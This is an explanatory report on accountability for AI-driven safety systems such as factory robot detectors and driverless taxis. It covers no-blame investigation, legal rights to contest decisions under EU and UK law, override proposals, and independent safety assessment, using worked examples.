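The department is modelling the inspectors on Britain's air, marine and rail accident branches. Air investigators follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation. The annex makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation. It also protects witness statements and cockpit recordings, which a designated authority may release for another purpose only if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

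Aviation safety also relies on reports of events that hurt nobody. To encourage such reports, regulators and airlines developed the idea of a just culture. The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 defines it as a culture in which people are not punished for conduct in line with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

A contractor who followed the job sheet and tested the robot while standing up made an honest error. That does not describe a contractor who signed the sheet without testing anything, or a manager who released the network after seeing that it missed kneeling people.

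Many cases are less clear. Suppose the contractor knew that a kneeling test was good practice but skipped it to have the line running by six, as every contractor at that factory did. A prosecutor might call this reckless, while colleagues would call it normal. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that who draws the line between honest error and recklessness matters more than where it is drawn. People will trust the protection less if their own manager decides than if an independent panel does.

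### Does protection bring in more reports?

Supporters most often cite figures from Denmark. In 2001 the Danish parliament changed the law so that air traffic controllers and pilots could report incidents confidentially and without punishment. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received about 15 reports in the year before the new system and about 980 in the system's first year.

The increase is too large to be due to chance. But the law also made reporting compulsory and punished people who failed to report, so the figures cannot show how much of the increase was due to the protection. They also do not show that accidents became rarer, but they do suggest that controllers had known about hundreds of problems that had not reached anyone who could fix them.

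Protecting individuals may do less to get a company to report problems, because the company also worries about its sales and authorisation. When the UK government asked for evidence on its safety principles for automated vehicles in 2025, many respondents supported no-blame investigations, but some feared that companies would deliberately leave out minor incidents unless the law made them report everything. Only 7 of the 80 responses came from technology developers or vehicle manufacturers, so most of the support probably came from people inspectors would never investigate.

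The Danish combination therefore seems a better model for cars than protection alone. An engineer who reports a mistake needs protection from punishment, and the company should be legally required to pass the report on.

### Whether anyone still answers in public

The main objection is that nobody has to answer publicly for the injury. The man with the box could receive his £30,000 in a private settlement with an insurer that had no part in designing the car. The inspectors might decide not to investigate. Even if they did investigate, the act does not guarantee that anyone outside government would see the report, because it leaves publication to regulations.

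The Department for Transport says that shifting the focus from individual culpability to the whole system ensures accountability. Inspectors can demand an explanation and question it, which is part of accountability, but they cannot impose consequences, and a company could ignore their recommendations. European aviation law requires anyone who receives a safety recommendation to reply within 90 days and explain any refusal to act. The British government could probably use section 68 to introduce a similar rule for cars, which would make companies explain themselves without assigning blame.

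Supporters also reply that investigation and prosecution can run side by side if they have separate rules of evidence. This happened after a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed 11 people. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch looked for the cause while Sussex Police investigated the pilot. In 2016 the High Court let the police have the cockpit camera film, which existed independently of the investigation, but not the pilot's statements to investigators. A jury acquitted him of manslaughter in 2019. Under the same approach, a prosecutor could use the driverless taxi's recordings but not what an engineer had told the inspectors.

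The separation between safety investigation and blame is weaker in civil cases. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal allowed relatives of a man killed in a plane crash to use the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's report in their negligence claim. This helps people who cannot afford their own investigation, but gives witnesses a reason to be guarded. In the United States, by contrast, nobody may use the conclusions of the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents at chemical plants, in a suit for damages. British ministers will have to choose between these approaches when they write the rules for automated vehicles.

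Physical evidence is harder to keep separate, because there is only one crashed car. Inspectors are allowed to keep the car for as long as they need it and use reasonable force to examine it, so a defendant's expert who later wants to test the lidar may find it in pieces. Inspectors could reduce this problem by inviting experts from the other parties to watch the examination.

British factories have even less separation, because in England and Wales the Health and Safety Executive both investigates industrial accidents and prosecutes employers and individuals. If the robot accident happened there, the contractor would have to describe the Sunday test to a possible prosecutor.

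## The case for letting affected people challenge decisions themselves

After an accident in an English factory, inspectors decide what to examine and whether to prosecute, while the injured worker waits to hear from them. People who support direct challenges want her to have rights she can use without waiting for an official, a company or an insurer to act.

Supporters mainly argue that people who bear a risk notice harms that designers miss. Workers beside the robot arm know that people kneel to free jammed straps, but the engineers who chose the training pictures may never have seen this. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a road when she found a delivery robot standing on the kerb ramp she needed. The robot was waiting to cross, as its makers intended. Her university paused the trial after she complained in public.

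Direct rights also protect people when the regulator has other priorities. An inspectorate with 20 inspectors and 5,000 factories may not send anyone to investigate one worker's broken shoulder. If the worker can go to court, she still gets a hearing.

The argument is weaker for rare faults, because affected people are most useful as critics when a fault is visible and keeps happening. Workers beside the arm saw it slow down for crates and overalls every shift, but there was no sign that the new network missed kneeling people until someone was injured.

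### What a person can still dispute

People have no time to appeal a split-second safety decision before it takes effect. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, count speed among the limits on contestability, along with trade secrets and unequal resources. A challenge therefore has to address the system's design, its permission to operate or the harm already done.

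In the car case, the injured man could dispute the design by arguing that the car should slow down whenever it cannot tell a person from a sign. He could dispute the permission to operate by asking the authorities to keep driverless taxis off streets where people unload vans. Neither challenge would undo the injury to his leg, for which he can only seek compensation, but both could protect other pedestrians.

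Firefighters and residents in San Francisco raised a real problem with driverless taxis at a hearing in 2023, but the hearing gave them no power over the regulator's decision. By August, the city's fire department had recorded 55 occasions that year on which the taxis got in the way of its crews. The California Public Utilities Commission listened to hours of comments, then voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides at all hours. A week later, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its fleet at the state's request.

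### The GDPR and the AI Act

The best-known right to contest an automated decision is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It covers decisions about individuals that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The law's examples are the refusal of an online credit application and automated recruitment. If a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can contest it, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

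Even if this article covered the robot case, its remedy would not suit the injury. A human reviewer could agree that Tuesday's footage shows a person and correct the score, but the worker's shoulder would still be broken. A lawyer might argue that the article does apply, since the cameras filmed the worker and the network scored the image with no human involved. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) notes that the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA.

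Article 15 may help her more, because it lets her ask the factory for a copy of her personal data, which could include the footage and the score of 0.31 if the system kept them. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the court held that people subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims a trade secret must let an authority or court weigh the secret against the person's right.

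The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86*, and the European Commission publishes the current wording on its AI Act Service Desk. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

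Article 86 mentions health and safety but leaves out most systems that control physical danger. It applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so it does not cover AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine or car. It also excludes point 2 of that annex, which covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Someone who lives beside a gas installation that AI helps to control therefore cannot use the article. According to a legal opinion from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right matters only where the GDPR does not already provide one.

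Article 85 is broader, allowing anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the act to complain to the market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on the market. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Article 85 has no exception for infrastructure, so once the high-risk duties start in December 2027, pedestrians could complain about AI that manages traffic lights as a safety component, although they could not demand an explanation under Article 86.

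The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of either article, but Article 85 does not apply to the robot now that machinery is in Section B. The Omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office act on Article 85 complaints about some systems, but not about AI related to products listed in Annex I, which include machines and cars. The worker can still report the detector to the machinery authority, because a separate EU regulation on market surveillance requires authorities to have a procedure for following up complaints about risky products.

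### Making the manufacturer hand over evidence

A claim under the new Product Liability Directive suits the robot case better, because it is based on an injury and gives the injured person a way to obtain evidence. Suppose the factory is in Germany and installed the new detector in 2027, and the court accepts that this version reached the market after 9 December 2026. German accident insurance bars most claims against the injured worker's employer, but she can still sue the detector's supplier or the robot's manufacturer for compensation for her pain.

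She first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A medical report and a colleague's statement that the arm slowed for people standing but not for her might be enough. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The supplier would have to produce its test results, and she would learn that only 60 of its 12,000 test pictures of people showed someone kneeling.

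She still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during reasonably foreseeable use.

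If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the injured person needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The supplier might argue that it sold the detector only for detecting people who are standing. The worker would reply that people working beside a conveyor can be expected to kneel, and that a factory cannot choose its workers' posture. The supplier might also argue that every detector misses some people, which is harder to answer.

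Disclosure only helps if the evidence exists and the company admits to having it. In a 2025 trial in Florida over a fatal crash, the plaintiffs needed their own expert to recover data that Tesla had said it could not find. Cost is another obstacle. If a claim for pain is worth 15,000 euros and an expert on neural networks charges 20,000, the claimant may need a union or an insurer to support the case, even with the presumptions in her favour.

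### Asking an authority to act

British law provides a cheaper remedy for people harmed by self-driving cars, but they cannot start the process themselves. Section 35 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, in *Part 1 Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), lets the transport secretary issue a redress notice to a company if road users have suffered "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance" because the company failed to meet a regulatory requirement or its car committed a traffic infraction. The wording covers harms too small for a lawsuit, such as an hour's delay behind a stalled taxi.

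Only the minister can issue the notice, and the minister does not have to. The man with the box could write and ask for one, but the section gives him no right to a reply. The act requires the minister to send the company a notice of intent first, setting out the reasons and the proposed terms, and to consider its response. It has no matching step for the injured person. Like the rest of the scheme, section 35 is not yet in force.

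British road users have little more say over the permission itself. The minister must by law consult organisations that represent them when preparing the statement of safety principles. The minister can also suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone while making enquiries, and a well-documented complaint could raise that suspicion. Regulations may allow reviews of decisions to authorise a vehicle, or appeals against them, but the act does not specify whether a pedestrian could bring one. A pedestrian could ask for judicial review, in which the court would examine whether the minister acted lawfully but would be reluctant to decide for itself whether the car was safe.

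In the United States, any interested person can petition the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate a possible vehicle defect. The agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons if it refuses, but it can take much longer. It received a petition about sudden acceleration in Tesla cars in late 2019 and denied it in January 2021, having concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. The petitioner still got a public, reasoned reply, which section 35 does not guarantee. However, a federal appeals court held in 1988 that courts cannot review the agency's refusal to pursue a suspected defect.

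### Leaving danger and taking part in decisions at work

Workers have rights that pedestrians lack, because they have a continuing relationship with the company that exposes them to the risk. Under the European Union's 1989 framework directive on safety at work, an employer may not penalise workers for leaving their workstation when there is serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. This is the closest the law comes to a challenge in real time, because a worker can leave without first persuading anyone that the detector is faulty.

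But she can use the right only if she knows about the danger, and on the Tuesday nothing warned her that the arm would fail to slow. The right is more useful to her colleagues on the Wednesday, when they can refuse to enter the zone until someone has tested the detector with a kneeling person.

The same directive gives workers a say earlier on, by requiring employers to consult them or their representatives when planning new technology that affects safety. Workers can also appeal to the labour inspectorate if they think the employer's precautions are inadequate. If the factory had told its safety representative that a new detector would arrive on Sunday, the representative could have asked whether it had been tested on people kneeling at the conveyor. It would be a poor argument for the factory to call the change to this safety component a routine software update rather than new technology,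 since the update changed when the arm slows down.

The injured worker could combine several of these routes:

| Route | What she could get | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR request to the factory | Footage of the accident and the network's score | The system may not have kept them |
| Explanation under the AI Act | Nothing | Article 86 does not cover machinery |
| Complaint to the machinery authority | An investigation, and perhaps a recall | The authority decides how far to go |
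| Product liability claim | The supplier's test results, and money for her pain | Cost, and the date the detector reached the market |
| Rights at work | Protection if she leaves; an appeal to the labour inspectorate | Nobody could see the danger beforehand |

She would probably do best to request the footage at once, before the system overwrites it, then report the detector to the authority, and sue last. Only consultation before the update could have prevented her injury, and that depended on the factory recognising that the update mattered.

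### How companies respond to a challenge

It is hard to tell from a written right alone what will happen when people use it. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 real challenges to AI systems, including those used for benefit cuts, exam grades and facial recognition. They found that companies and authorities commonly denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted who could complain, or kept information secret. One case was the 2023 crash in which a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian. Cruise at first left key details about the dragging out of its report to California regulators, and the full severity emerged only after outside scrutiny.

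Four of the challenges succeeded within the year they began, including the one against the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. In each, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to one institution's decision, and the institution had a cheap alternative. At the other extreme, people in Idaho whose care budgets an algorithm had cut won a settlement in 2017, but the state had not fully carried it out by 2026.

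The robot worker has an obvious injury, and the factory could run the arm slowly while someone fixes the detector. Tracing responsibility is harder because the supplier, manufacturer and integrator can each blame the others. The Idaho case suggests a way to deal with this problem. When the state called its formula a trade secret, the claimants argued that it had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. The worker could similarly ask who tested the update on kneeling people and who consulted the workforce, which are easier questions to answer than why a neural network produced 0.31.

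Pi and colleagues chose the 43 cases for their variety from public sources, which probably leave out people who complained quietly and gave up. The cases therefore do not provide a success rate.

### Why an explanation is not enough

Suppose the supplier tells the worker that the network would have detected a person if her head had been 40 centimetres higher. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, because it describes a small change to the input that would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such an explanation, on its own, does not justify overturning a decision, even if it sounds like an admission.

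The examples come from lending and education. A rejected borrower learns that an almost identical applicant would have got the loan. If both deserve the same answer, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the explanation does not show which. Another method, LIME, fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one case. It might reveal that asking for a larger loan improved the borrower's chances, which seems absurd. That would show that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near her case, but most models make errors somewhere, so it is weak evidence that her own refusal was a mistake.

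The worker is in a better position than a rejected borrower, because everyone knows that a person was kneeling beside the conveyor, while nobody can observe whether the borrower would have repaid. But she still needs evidence that the miss was a defect and not an error that even a well-made detector would occasionally make. Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision, and all three can be adapted to her case.

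Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models disagree about the same case. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a network starts with, so the same method and pictures can produce many networks of similar accuracy. Suppose 14 of 20 equally good lending models would approve a loan and 6 would refuse it. At least 6 models are wrong whichever answer is right, so a model drawn at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this borrower. In general, if a share *a* of the models predicts yes, the chance of error is at least the smaller of *a* and 1 − *a*.

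An expert could train the robot's detector 20 times in the same way and show each version the frame from Tuesday. If 14 versions reported a person, the supplier could have found the weakness by comparing a few of them before release. If no version reported a person, the training pictures would more likely be the cause.

Agreement between models would not clear the supplier, however. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had a language model sort 1,200 parliamentary questions into 21 topics using eight set-ups. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, yet the label changed with the set-up for 24.3 per cent of the questions. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups agreed on a label that differed from the one human coders had chosen.

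People could also challenge a decision because the input was wrong. A borrower might prove that the bank had recorded the wrong salary, and the worker might prove that a camera had slipped out of position. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend "what-if" access, which would let people try a limited number of other inputs and see the results. The worker could test the detector on photographs of people kneeling, crouching and bending at the same spot. If it missed most of them, she would have strong evidence that her accident was not a fluke.

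The last kind is overruling evidence, which is relevant facts the model didn't take into account. A student accused of cheating might produce her handwritten drafts. In the factory, the conveyor's jam sensor had reported a fault a minute earlier, so someone was likely to come and kneel beside the conveyor. If the integrator had connected that signal to the safety controller, the arm could have slowed regardless of the network's output.

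Companies will object that retraining networks is expensive and that open access could expose their secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but argue that without such evidence the right to contest may mean nothing. Their account assumes that both sides want the right answer, as a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. But a manufacturer facing a damages claim wants to win, and they leave open who should supply the evidence and mediate in such disputes. They read the GDPR as already giving people rights to much of this evidence, but a court's power to order disclosure in a product liability case gives the worker a firmer basis for obtaining it.

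### A right to override

All these routes leave the system running while people argue about it. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a power to interrupt it. The proposal covers electricity networks, public buildings and traffic signals, whose automated settings can harm people for hours or weeks. Unlike operator contestability, which gives the person at the controls grounds to reject an output, the proposal also lets people outside the control room seek a pause.

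The override process has three levels. An engineer on duty can stop the algorithm for up to four hours if there is immediate danger. A city official can pause it for up to 72 hours when measurements pass an agreed limit. A civic board that includes community representatives can suspend it for up to 30 days if the harm is serious or persistent. Any resident can request an override, but only the official or the board can order one longer than four hours.

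The limits cover safety, accessibility, quality of service and unequal harm. One suggested safety limit is a predicted rate of one hazard per 10,000 hours, or about one every 14 months of continuous running. For inequality in power cuts, Mushkani divides the share of one group's electricity demand that goes unmet by the share for everyone else. A result of 1 means equal treatment, and the suggested limit is 1.2.

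Mushkani tested the idea in three computer simulations. In the first, a power shortage forced cuts over one day, and the normal controller placed most of the burden on customers with medical or accessibility needs. In the second, a community centre's heating turned down at eight in the evening although older people stayed until ten. In the third, traffic signals across a grid of 16 junctions favoured cars. The override switched each system to a simpler, safer fallback.

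| Simulation | Measure | Normal control | With override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Unmet demand, protected customers | 49.72 MWh | 14.22 MWh |
| Electricity | Unmet demand, other customers | 26.78 MWh | 62.29 MWh |
| Heating | Uncomfortable hours for older people | 2 | 0 |
| Heating | Energy used by the building | 6,920.5 kWh | 6,997.5 kWh |
| Traffic | Median wait for pedestrians | 90.4 seconds | 55.9 seconds |
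| Traffic | Average delay for vehicles | 48.2 seconds | 54.2 seconds |

The inequality ratio for electricity fell from 5.61 to 0.69. Buses ran more regularly, with the average deviation from their planned spacing falling from 1.59 to 0.87 minutes. The heating override used only about 1 per cent more energy. But the total electricity shortage stayed the same, so the electricity override moved the harm to other customers, whose unmet demand more than doubled. That may be fair, because losing power is more dangerous for someone who depends on medical equipment, but the other customers might want to challenge the override too.

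The results show that the fallbacks can work as designed in a simplified model. The data were synthetic, and Mushkani warns against treating the figures as forecasts for any real city. Some of the improvement was built into the design, since a fallback that gives pedestrians a green signal in every cycle will shorten their wait. Most importantly, the simulations did not include a civic board deciding whether to act, so they cannot show whether residents would use the power well or how quickly they would get a decision.

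### When stopping the system is dangerous

The main objection to overrides is that they can create new hazards. Someone who cuts the power to a chemical plant may stop the cooling along with the reaction. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a driverless taxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car then stayed there even if it was blocking the road.

Returning to an earlier version can also be risky. Suppose the factory's safety committee could demand the old detector back after the accident. That detector may have been better at detecting kneeling people, but it missed more people overall in the supplier's tests. A supervisor frustrated by its false alarms might also switch it off.

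Mushkani replies by allowing only fallback states that engineers have validated in advance through simulations and drills. Factories already apply this idea to the emergency stop, which any worker can press without proving that something is wrong. Under the international standard for machines' electrical equipment, designers choose between cutting the power at once and keeping it on to brake the machine first. If an instant cut would make the arm drop a casting, they choose the controlled stop.

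The better fallback for the robot would be to run the arm very slowly all the time until the supplier fixes the detector. Production would fall, but nobody's safety would depend on whether a network detected a kneeling person. A committee could order this without understanding the software, provided someone had already checked that the slow arm could not crush or trap a worker.

A fallback is safe only in the conditions its designers considered. Pulling over is sensible for a car on an ordinary street, but not on a level crossing. Workers and residents can point out situations the designers forgot and insist that someone test them. To run those tests themselves, they would need access to the machine and its software, and the skill to judge the results.

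## The case for checking by approval bodies and independent assessors

Few pedestrians or factory workers could get that access, and fewer have the skill to use it, but a public authority or specialist firm can have both. Supporters of delegated auditability therefore argue that the public is safer when one competent body examines all the evidence than when everyone receives part of it.

The evidence for a single self-driving feature can include thousands of test results and simulation records. A company that had to publish something would choose a summary. For the robot's detector, that summary could leave out how few test pictures showed someone kneeling, but an assessor with access to the pictures could count how many did.

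A duty of confidence may also make companies more candid. In comments to the US road safety regulator, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's lobby, warned that safety documents contain years of private engineering work and that people suing a manufacturer could use its internal safety analyses as admissions. A company that fears this has a reason to write down fewer doubts.

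An authority that has examined five companies' cars also knows how quickly a good classifier recognises a person behind a box, which neither outsiders nor any of the five companies know. The Alliance wants authorities to judge each car only against the rules, without using what they learned from a competitor's car. That would protect trade secrets, but it would remove one of the best reasons for having a single body examine every company's cars.

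### Who checks for whom

*Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Deka and Sarkar, 2026) describes two ways of controlling which cars go on sale. In the European Union, Japan and India, an authority approves each vehicle type before it is sold. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests and investigates the cars afterwards.

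In type approval, the public relies on the state, which gives an approval authority its powers. The authority relies on a technical service, an organisation designated to carry out tests and audits. European Union machinery law uses notified bodies instead.

| Who | What they see | Who pays them | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The approval mark, and whatever the authority or company publishes | Nobody | To buy or ride; a pedestrian can refuse nothing |
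| The state | Accident statistics and the authority's reports on its work | Taxpayers | To permit a kind of product, or to designate an assessor |
| Approval authority (cars) | The application, the technical service's report and anything else it asks for | Manufacturers through fees, taxpayers, or both | The approval |
| Technical service (cars) | Test vehicles, the safety file, the company's staff and procedures | Usually the manufacturer | A favourable report |
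| Notified body (machines) | The design file and a sample, or the company's quality system | The manufacturer | The certificate |

The manufacturer usually chooses and pays its technical service or notified body, so a strict assessor risks losing a customer. European rules are meant to limit this pressure. A notified body may not tie its assessors' pay to the number of assessments they do or to the results, and it must report refusals to the authority that supervises it. An EU approval authority that refuses to approve a type of car must give its reasons to the authorities in the other member states.

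For a car, the technical service only reports, and a public official decides. A notified body, often a private company, issues the certificate itself, so a machine can go on sale without any public official having looked at it.

The authority that approved the taxi's driving system may be in a country where the injured man cannot vote, because countries that apply a UN regulation under a 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether new requirements on authorities' competence would also apply to countries that receive approvals. Britain's representative replied that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules.

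Carmakers in turn check their suppliers. Deka and Sarkar describe a common procedure in which a lidar supplier would assemble up to 18 kinds of evidence and sign a warrant, and the carmaker's quality staff would approve or reject the part before production. Some of what the approval authority learns about the lidar therefore comes through the carmaker.

EU authorities must also test samples from production after approval, and Japan added similar tests on 1 April 2026, after five manufacturers had admitted irregularities in their applications. But these tests mainly check whether new cars match the approved type. They could confirm that every taxi had the same classifier without revealing that it mistakes a man carrying a box for a sign.

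### The UN regulations of June 2026

The United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China.

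The UN Regulation and the global technical regulation (GTR) both cover systems that do all the driving in stated conditions, including those that may ask a person to take over (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The adopted text of Regulation 185 consists of the proposal WP.29/2026/137 and the amendments in WP.29-199-07 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The regulation applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

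Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that this was expected to take about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will then count as adopted and enter into force the same day, no earlier than the end of January 2027. Until then, the European Union can approve fully automated vehicles under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

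The global technical regulation does not bind anyone directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the agreement should start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must give written reasons if it decides that it cannot. The United States seems unlikely to introduce pre-sale approval soon. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA has withdrawn a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. The agency is now collecting comments on voluntary guidance.

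Older vehicle regulations often set a test and a pass mark. Japan's representative told the forum that the new ones rely more on the company's safety management system, its safety case and in-service monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

The safety management system must cover the driving system from design to retirement, and an outside auditor must examine it. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the approval authority or its technical service checks that the company's safety policy states its principles, recognises the risks at each stage, sets out who governs safety and explains how the company involves its staff. The policy must also give evidence of the company's commitment to safety, which is harder to verify than its governance structure.

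The safety case concerns the product. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how the manufacturer first uses the safety case to decide whether the system is ready, then submits it to the approval authority, which decides whether the system may go on the road. The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. Much of the manufacturer's evidence will come from simulation, so the manufacturer has to show that its virtual tests are credible.

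The company must keep monitoring its product after sale. According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, the draft sets out three types of report: prompt notification of critical events, a short-term report on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends.

The system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Consumer Reports and the carmakers' Alliance, which seldom want the same thing from a regulator, both complained that the draft guidance gave no way to measure this. The draft lets each manufacturer explain how it applies the standard and does not presume that any one approach is better. An auditor therefore has to judge the company's method of measurement as well as its results.

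Authorities are still working out how to carry out these checks. A British paper from September 2026 identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment, and assessments that have no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Japan raised concerns about driving systems that consist of a single AI model, because an investigator may be unable to reproduce a decision or find its cause. The official guidance is due for adoption in March 2027, so authorities could receive their first applications before they have agreed how to judge them.

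### A short safety case for the braking car

Suppose the taxi company claims in its safety case that on streets with a 40 km/h speed limit, its car will stop before hitting an adult who steps off the kerb 16 metres ahead. To argue for this, the company divides the claim into four smaller ones.

| Claim | Company's evidence | What an auditor would test |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect a person 16 metres away | Track tests by day and night | The same tests with a dirty lens, and with a van hiding half the person |
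| The software treats the person as a pedestrian within 0.4 seconds | 5,000 simulated crossings and 300 on a track | The slowest results instead of the average; people with boxes, prams and umbrellas |
| Once the brakes act, the car stops within 9 metres | Brake tests on a dry track | The same tests on a wet road with four passengers |
| An update cannot undo any of this | A written release procedure | The test records for the last three updates |

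The auditor can find one fault with a calculator. At 40 kilometres an hour the car covers 11.1 metres a second. If it slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs 8.8 metres to stop:

11.1² ÷ (2 × 7) = 8.8

That leaves 7.2 metres, or 0.65 seconds, for everything that happens before the brakes act. If brake pressure takes 0.2 seconds to build up, the software has 0.45 seconds, which is just enough for the claimed 0.4 seconds. On a wet road the car might slow by only 5 metres per second every second. It would then need 12.3 metres to stop, leaving 0.13 seconds for the software.

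The claim therefore holds only on dry roads. The company could limit the claim to dry roads, or program the car to pass parked vans at 30 kilometres an hour in the rain, which would give the software almost 0.9 seconds. If it does neither, the authority should refuse approval for wet roads.

The fault behind the man's broken leg is harder to find because it affects only some pedestrians. Suppose the software is too slow to recognise 7 per cent of people carrying large objects, and one pedestrian in 50 carries one. An auditor who watches 30 randomly chosen pedestrians cross has only a 4 per cent chance of seeing the fault. If all 30 carry large objects, the chance is 89 per cent. But the auditor has to think of testing such pedestrians, which takes experience or a tip from someone who has seen the car hesitate.

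The draft guidance allows assessors to do this. According to GlobalAutoRegs's (2026) summary of the working papers, assessors may base confirmatory tests on the claims in the safety case and test within, at the edge of or outside the conditions the system is designed for. The company's own tests should cover a broad range of road users' behaviour and characteristics. A proposal from the engineering body SAE would require the company to analyse the cause of any collision during its real-world tests. If the driving system contributed, the company would have to show before approval what it had changed.

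The auditor would also check the simulator, perhaps by repeating 20 of the track tests in software. If the simulated car recognises a person with a box in 0.3 seconds and the real one takes 0.9, the 5,000 simulated crossings provide very little evidence that the real car is safe.

### How independent an assessor has to be

The January 2026 draft of the UN rules called for an independent review of the safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the draft did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company, what qualifications they needed, or who would be responsible for a fault the reviewer missed. The Alliance wants companies to be able to use their own staff as reviewers, provided those staff are organisationally separate from the developers.

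IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, makes the assessor's independence depend on how much relies on the safety function. It has four safety integrity levels. Each sets a limit on dangerous failures, which for functions in frequent or continuous use is a rate per hour. The 2010 edition sets these minimum requirements for assessing the design and construction of the safety system and its software:

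| Level | Dangerous failures allowed | Least independent assessor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours | A person |
| 2 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours | A person, or a department if the design is new or complex |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours | A department, or an organisation if the design is new or complex |
| 4 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours | An organisation |

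An independent person took no part in the work being assessed and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation has separate management and resources, but it can belong to the same corporate group.

Suppose the robot's safety function has to meet level 2. A neural network is new technology in this role, so the assessor should come from another department. But that department has the same chief executive and sales target as the product manager who wants to release the update. The assessor can notice the team's mistakes but may not be independent enough to stop a release the whole company wants. Steel buyers have a stricter option. Deka and Sarkar describe one type of certificate that the steelmaker's own inspector signs, and another that someone from outside the steelmaker must countersign.

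The failure limits also don't fit the detector well. Engineers can calculate how often a relay will stick, and the standard prescribes careful development methods for ordinary software. But on the day of the accident nothing had broken, and the network was running exactly as its developers had built it.

In the supplier's tests, the network missed 0.6 per cent of pictures of people. If someone entered the zone once an hour and a single picture decided whether the arm slowed, the arm would fail to slow about once in 167 hours. Level 2 allows less than one failure in a million hours. The real cameras take many pictures of each person, which helps, but pictures of the same kneeling woman are so alike that the network may miss her in all of them. A good assessor would therefore ask how often the system misses a person for a whole visit to the zone.

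### When a machine needs a notified body

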